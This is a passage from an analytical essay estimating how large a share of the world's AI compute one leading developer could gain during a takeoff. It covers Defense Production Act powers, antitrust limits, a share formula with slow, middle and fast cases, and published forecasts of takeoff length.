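| Allocation (Title I) | Decide who gets materials, services and facilities | Possibly, including running data centers |
| Incentives (Title III) | Help pay for new production | Only by adding new capacity |
| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | Let companies coordinate despite antitrust law | Yes, if the owners agree |
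| Requisition (Title II) | Take property | No, because it expired in 1953 |

The government regularly uses its power to put its orders first, and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls that power well established. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Defense Department gives its contract with OpenBrain, the fictional leading developer, a "DX" rating, the highest priority. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before others, and a contractor passes the rating on when it buys what it needs for the work. Since Nvidia can change who receives a chip until the day it ships, such an order could put one developer ahead of every other customer. But the purchase would have to serve national defense, and a developer couldn't easily claim that for all of its research and commercial products.

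To reassign machines already in use, the government would need the Defense Production Act's allocation power, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as "largely untested since the Korean War". The government would have some good arguments for using it. The Act covers services and facilities, and cloud companies already sell computing time, so an order to sell it to someone else wouldn't require them to make a new product. The Act also protects companies from damages when they break a contract to obey an order, so Google's cloud customers couldn't win any from Google for complying.

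The objections are at least as strong:

- The government would be doing something close to requisition, and Congress let that power expire. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised it.
- The main beneficiary would be a private company, so the government would have to show why national defense required one company to have the compute.
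- To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, essential to national defense and unavailable in sufficient amounts by other means.
- The owners would expect payment, and the Constitution requires it if the government takes their property. If the world has 40 million H100e, 30% of them would cost about $320 billion a year at the lowest rate that Anthropic could be paying SpaceX, or perhaps half that at normal prices.

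Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, and their colleagues expected "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. They suggested that the government might win the executives over by bringing them into the project. That seems the most realistic version of consolidation. A court could suspend a contested order within days, whereas companies that agreed to a sale could start handing over machines within weeks, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1.

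The Act also needs regular renewal. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then set most of its powers to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill would extend them for five years and add conditions for using Title I, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Press reports from November still describe the Act as a tool the president can use.

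### How the government has used the threat

The Trump administration has been willing to use the Defense Production Act widely. In June 2026, Trump invoked it for munitions and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy (Grabow 2026, *The Defense Production Act*).

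Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models, but the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gave it until Friday of that week to agree, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Some experts told AP that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and could lead to lawsuits. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found that the Act's ambiguities "cut both ways".

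By Friday the administration had apparently dropped that threat and instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Lawfare reported. This could have cut Anthropic's compute sharply, because the broadest reading of Hegseth's order would have required defense contractors, including Amazon and Google, to stop doing business with Anthropic. Rozenshtein called that "effectively a death sentence" in a Lawfare discussion. That reading didn't take hold, and both companies signed much larger compute deals with Anthropic in April. Still, the episode shows that a government can also lower a developer's share.

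In November, Pentagon leaders reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. A Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened" and that no such proposal was made, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive, but an official told The Washington Post that the government could make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*.

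The government was not trying to give one AI developer another's machines in either case. The Pentagon's stated aim is to make the military "AI-first", which it can pursue by buying from several labs. A transfer as large as the one in AI 2027 would probably take a war or a crisis that officials believed only one lab could handle. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise suggested that emergencies might be the right time to use the allocation power. In such a crisis, though, the government could give one developer a dominant share within months, which no merger or parent company could do.

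### Antitrust

Antitrust law is much better at stopping mergers than at stopping a company from growing on its own. Under their 2023 guidelines, US antitrust agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it significantly increases concentration and gives the combined company over 30% of a market. A leading lab that tried to buy a large cloud company or another leading lab would face a long review, even if regulators disagreed about whether to measure its share of chips, cloud services or AI models.

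A developer could rent or buy half of the world's AI compute without approval in advance. Regulators would have to show that it had a monopoly and had gained or kept it unfairly, and US courts rarely find a monopoly when a company has less than half of a market. Such cases also take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. A takeoff lasting months would end long before a similar case reached trial, though a judge might agree to freeze the developer's deals at the start.

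Regulators can put pressure on deals between labs and their suppliers. In January 2025, FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could affect other companies' access to compute. In the Google search case, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025. If regulators forced cloud companies to sell such stakes, the leading labs would lose investors that also supply them with chips.

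Title VII of the DPA also lets the president approve agreements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. This power doesn't expire with the rest of the Act. During the pandemic, FEMA, the US disaster agency, took about three months to set up such an agreement for medical supplies. Competing labs could use one to pool their compute for a joint project, but the owners would have to agree, and the leading lab would have to share control of the result.

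## Adding the routes together and comparing them with the length of a takeoff

A developer in a hurry wouldn't choose between ordering chips, starting data centers, renting machines and buying companies. It would try all of them at once. To add the routes together, the share formula needs a term for existing machines as well as new ones. As before, s is the developer's starting share, f is the fraction of new compute it takes, and G is the world's growth factor. Let r be the fraction of everyone else's existing machines that the developer wins, whether by renting, merging or government order. The others start with 1 − s of the stock, so

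share = (s + r(1 − s) + f(G − 1)) ÷ G

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer has 4.8 million H100e, 12% of a world stock of 40 million. Its automated research is starting to produce better models sooner and increase customer spending. The world's stock triples every year.

### Three cases

| Case | Existing machines won (r) | Part of new compute (f) | April 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
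|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | None | One fifth | 14% | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| Middle | 5% | One third | 20% | 24% | 28% | 31% |
| Fast | 20% | Two thirds | 39% | 45% | 54% | 63% |

The slow case needs no unusual events. The developer's orders arrive on time and give it 16 million new H100e in the first year. If new chips need half as much power per H100e as those at Colossus 2, running them would take about 7 GW. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40–50% of new compute between them in 2027, so a fifth for one of them would be at the low end of an even split.

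In the middle case, the developer wins 1.8 million H100e from other users, more than SpaceX had at its two Memphis sites in June 2026. It also gets 27 million new H100e, which need about 11 GW, more than the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list will have when complete. For this to happen, another large owner would have to do what SpaceX did, the owners of late projects would have to sell, and suppliers would have to give the developer most of the output they haven't yet promised to anyone.

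In the fast case, the developer takes 7 million H100e from other users, more than Google owned at the end of 2025. It also gets 53 million new H100e, which need about 23 GW and cost roughly $1 trillion at $45 billion per gigawatt. Its share of the world's AI compute passes half after about nine months. The developer probably couldn't do this just by paying high prices, because Nvidia would have to break its contracts with most of its customers and a company as large as Google would have to give up its machines. The most likely cause would be a government deciding to consolidate compute in one developer during a crisis.

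The formula assumes that the developer gets the existing machines on the first day and its full share of new chips from the start. Real contracts and lead times would delay both. If the developer rents and orders as much in each period as a generous buyer probably could, it has 14–17% of the world's compute after three months, 26–31% after a year and 37–47% after two. Its share starts close to the slow case, reaches the middle case in about a year and then overtakes it.

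Existing machines help most at the beginning. In the fast case, the machines won from others account for 13 percentage points of the developer's share in April 2027, 6 points in January 2028 and 2 points a year later, because the world's stock keeps growing. So renting does little for a developer that wants half of the world's compute within a year. It needs 69% of the new compute if it wins none of other users' machines, 67% if it wins 5% of them and 60% if it wins 20%. To reach half on the first day, it would have to take 43% of everyone else's machines.

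Slower growth in the world's AI compute hardly changes the one-year results. If the stock grew 2.5-fold instead of threefold, the developer would have 17% of it in the slow case, 27% in the middle case and 52% in the fast case.

### How long a takeoff might last

Estimates of takeoff length depend on the chosen start and end points. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, measured from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate 100%. His best guess was that reaching 100% needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms, as reaching 20%. In his simulations, which included rising investment, the median time from 20% to 100% was three years.

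The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, uses later milestones. It covers the time from an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a lab's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that getting from the first milestone to the second would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

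The length of a takeoff in this model depends mostly on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Once AI does all the coding and research, a lab's chips limit how many experiments it can run. Further gains come mainly from better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Five doublings take about eight months if each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and about 22 months if each takes 1.2 times as long.

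With the model's median settings, and with no gains from extra compute or better coding, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But the doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Some of the slower takeoffs stall, and the lab then needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

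The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. In the older version of the forecasting model, a lab benefited from better algorithms immediately, but a real lab has to train a new AI first. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suspects that the model still leaves out some steps that can't overlap. To account for them, he sets a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in a quarter of his simulations. The group's forecasts assume that nobody, including governments, deliberately slows AI progress.

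Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), a study of software-only takeoffs from the research group Forethought, relies on the downward trend in how much computing AI needs to reach a given level of performance. Such a takeoff must slow down as algorithms approach their limits. The paper estimates those limits using interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In an online discussion, one of the authors accepted that the uncertainty is much wider than the paper's simulations allowed for, which makes a very dramatic takeoff more likely than they suggested.

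Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether a takeoff would sustain itself at all. They asked whether better AI would keep speeding up AI progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. Their answer uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

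- **Return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1.
- **Capability from better algorithms.** When algorithms become three times as efficient, models gain about seven points on the index.
- **Research effort from better models.** This is how much each extra point adds to effective research effort. The authors have almost no direct evidence for it.

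For a takeoff to sustain itself, those seven points must roughly triple research effort again, which takes about 15% per point. One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

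Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in staff productivity is usually larger than the gain in research as a whole. But the return to research may be higher than 1. They also cite an estimate that algorithms have improved tenfold a year, counting all kinds of training methods. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and Anthropic's 9% would already exceed it. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

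Cunningham and colleagues explain how such a takeoff could end early, though they don't estimate how long it would last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

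In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has since given a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028, but such an AI could arrive without the growth rate tripling.

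### Shares when the takeoff ends

The table lists the AI Futures Project's probability estimates from December 2025 alongside the developer's share in each case. It assumes the developer starts expanding when the takeoff begins.

| Time since the takeoff began | Chance of superintelligence by then | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26–30% | 17% | 28% | 54% |
| 3 years | 43–60% | 20% | 33% | 65% |

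The three-year figures assume that the world's stock grows 27-fold, which would take enormous investment. If the stock only doubled every year, the figures would be 19%, 31% and 62%.

A takeoff lasting less than a year would therefore probably end with the leader holding less than a third of the world's AI compute. In a six-month takeoff, the leader would do most of its research on machines it had ordered before the takeoff began. A three-year takeoff would leave time to build new factories and power plants, and the leader could take a larger share of new compute each year, though its competitors would have the same three years to order chips.

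The developer may get some warning before the takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, estimates in the 2026 update that AI currently doubles coding speed at the leading labs. He expects the gain above normal speed to double every five months, and an Automated Coder to arrive when coding is 20 times as fast as normal. Starting from August 2026, coding would be five times as fast in June 2027. It would be 20 times as fast after about 21 months, so the takeoff would begin around May 2028.

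A developer that took this as its signal to expand would have eleven months before the takeoff began. Chips ordered in June 2027 could arrive by then, and a site that copied the Colossus method could be ready if construction went well. On the realistic path from 12%, the developer would have roughly a quarter of the world's compute, or slightly more, when the takeoff began. But a lab's staff can easily misjudge coding speed, as the range of estimates shows. Kokotajlo treats a 4% gain as roughly the lower bound for today, while Anthropic's staff report a fourfold speedup.

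A developer could run short of money in a short takeoff if AI improves mainly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. Coding is one of those tasks, and customers would pay for improvements in it, but if a developer hopes to sell AI to the whole economy, its revenue might grow much more slowly than its research advances. It would then struggle to pay for even a third of the world's new compute.

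### If AI speeds up chipmaking and construction

All these cases use lead times from 2025 and 2026, and AI might shorten them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, and helps produce more chips. Lifland thinks automating hardware work takes longer than automating software research, but that a year might be enough to make a substantial difference.

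Chip design probably offers little within a year. AI 2027 already assumed that leading companies would use AI to design specialized chips in 2027. It estimated that the average chip made that year would be 2.4 times as good as an H100, compared with 2.2 times without AI's help. That is a gain of only 9%, even in a scenario where AI does research thousands of times faster, though AI 2027 expected most of the AI researchers to work on other things. Manufacturing a new design also takes months, and testing and correcting it often takes longer.

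Running existing factories better could help sooner. AI 2027 expected TSMC's packaging lines and the memory makers' plants to double their raw capacity every year, but their output to grow only 1.65-fold because each generation of chips is harder to make. If AI solved all of those manufacturing problems, output could grow about 20% more each year. AI is well suited to this work because factories collect a lot of data and can test changes quickly.

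Construction is harder to speed up. AI could draw up plans, prepare permit applications and schedule crews, and robots could ease the shortage of electricians. But building enough robots would require factories and parts that have their own lead times. However fast the crews worked, they would still have to wait for turbines and transformers.

Faster building also doesn't raise a developer's share much if everyone benefits. If the world's stock grew fivefold in a year, the developer would have 18% in the slow case, 30% in the middle case and 59% in the fast case. These shares are only a few points higher than with threefold growth, because f stays the same.

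The best version of the argument is that the developer could trade access to its AI for chips. Suppose it gave TSMC and the memory makers private access to its best models, this raised their output by 20%, and the developer got all of the extra chips. A developer that would otherwise have taken a fifth of new compute would then take a third. That would move it from the slow case to the middle case without taking any chips from other customers. But TSMC would have to trust an outside model with its most valuable secrets, the extra chips would still take months to arrive, and competitors with good models would offer the same deal. So AI could help a developer a lot in the second year of a takeoff, but much less in the first six months.

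### If better algorithms make up for fewer chips

A developer with much better algorithms might not need half of the world's chips. If its algorithms need only a quarter as much computing as everyone else's, its 12% of the chips do as much as 48% would with ordinary algorithms, which gives it 35% of the world's effective compute. It would reach half if its algorithms were 7.3 times as efficient as everyone else's.

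The lead required for that depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, the developer needs to be about 22 months ahead of the rest of the world, and if they become ten times as efficient, about ten months. In a takeoff that improved algorithms a hundredfold in a year, five months would be enough. This is the strongest reason to think that a developer could dominate AI in a fast software-only takeoff without a dominant share of chips.

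Current leads are much shorter than ten months. The 2026 update estimates that the leading American model is about four months ahead of the leading Chinese one, but says the real gap is probably larger. At the two current rates, a four-month lead is equivalent to having 1.4 to 2.2 times as many chips, which would make 12% of the chips equivalent to 16–23%. Kokotajlo doesn't expect any company to get as far ahead as the fictional OpenBrain does in AI 2027. Algorithms also spread when employees change jobs, hackers steal them or competitors work out the same idea, whereas a competitor can't copy a data center.

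Developers may need more compute to benefit from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. They also give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or its training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 1 and algorithms become 100 times as efficient, capability stays at 1 because the model doesn't have enough compute to use them. If compute then doubles, capability rises to 4. If training works anything like this, the developer with the most compute would benefit most from new algorithms.

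Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments. In AI 2027's projection, the leading company runs about a million superintelligent AI researchers at 50 times human thinking speed on only 6% of its compute, but uses 35% for their experiments and another 20% to make synthetic training data. With so much labor available, experiments would become the scarce input, and a developer would want more chips than before.

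A leading developer could also choose research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland expects labs to do this once they have vast amounts of AI labor, and he counts it as a reason for a faster takeoff. Nobody knows how far this could reduce the need for experiments. The main attempt to measure how well labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

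A large lead in algorithms could therefore give a developer much of the advantage of a dominant share. The developer would still have reason to seek more chips, because it could use each new chip better than anyone else.

### If everyone sees the leap

A visible leap in one developer's models could help it get chips. Investors would be more willing to lend to it, owners of slower businesses would be more willing to rent it their machines, and suppliers might want a stake in it. A failing lab might sell its compute while its machines were still valuable. Both r and f in the formula would rise.

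But the same news would reach other buyers. Epoch AI notes that if four or five developers expand quickly, instead of only OpenAI and Anthropic, they will use up the compute outside the leading labs sooner. The leader could earn more from each chip than its competitors, and so outbid them for some machines. But Google and Meta own most of the machines they use, so they could keep them without having to outbid anyone.

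Cunningham and colleagues model a single company's revenue loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips. They assume the company can buy those chips without moving the price much. That is reasonable for a company that buys a tenth of the new chips, but not for one that wants two-thirds of them. Even the leading labs' much smaller gains in 2026 came with sharply higher rents.

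If sellers become afraid of the leader, its share could fall. Suppose SpaceX and others take back rented machines that make up 2% of the world's existing AI compute, and suppliers limit the developer to a tenth of new compute because they don't want to depend on it. After a year, the developer's share falls from 12% to 10%. This is a real risk for a developer like Anthropic, which rents from its competitors, though long contracts reduce the risk.

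Governments and local residents could slow the developer further. Opposition from residents led companies to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Texas stopped issuing data center permits later in the year, even though no takeoff was under way. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if progress still depends on more compute, even small delays in releasing models would reduce revenue and slow the next round of expansion. A leap in AI capabilities that frightened officials could lead to much longer delays.

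An alarmed government might instead decide that its country needed the leader to win and give it other companies' machines. It would be more likely to do so if it feared a foreign rival more than the company itself. Since either response is plausible, a visible leap makes very high and very low shares more likely without clearly changing the middle estimate. Delays seem more likely than transfers at first, because one official can stop a project, while moving millions of chips takes the cooperation of many companies.

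### Putting new machines to work

A developer that suddenly gained millions of H100e couldn't use all of them immediately. If its software ran only on Nvidia chips, it would have little immediate use for Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs, which made up nearly a fifth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which already uses all three kinds of chip, could start using new machines much sooner.

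AI should be good at adapting the software. Engineers can run a program on the new chip, check its answer and measure its speed, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is this easy. There is less to gain once the software works. In the paper's example, if kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a chip, reach 50% of the chip's possible speed, perfecting them can only double their speed.

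A lab can use scattered machines for most of its work, because large training runs take up a minority of its compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In AI 2027's projection for late 2027, training takes about a fifth of the leader's total compute. A developer could put its largest training run on its biggest site and use the rented machines to run experiments, generate synthetic data, serve customers and run copies of its AI researchers. Some experiments are large training runs, though, and a 50 MW site can't run many of those at once.

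Each site also needs storage, security and fast connections before a developer can safely run its best models there. Security matters more in a takeoff, because the model is what competitors would most like to steal. SpaceX's machines are in a competitor's buildings, so Anthropic might hesitate to run an unreleased model on them. A developer could use such sites for older models and move its secret work to its own data centers, but the move would also take time.

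These delays mostly affect the first few months. In the middle case, the developer has 20% of the world's compute in April 2027, but its working share would be 15% if it could use only half of the machines it had gained by then. By January 2028, it would have had time to adapt its software, and only the newest machines would still be idle. If those were a tenth of the machines it had gained, its working share would be 25% instead of 28%.
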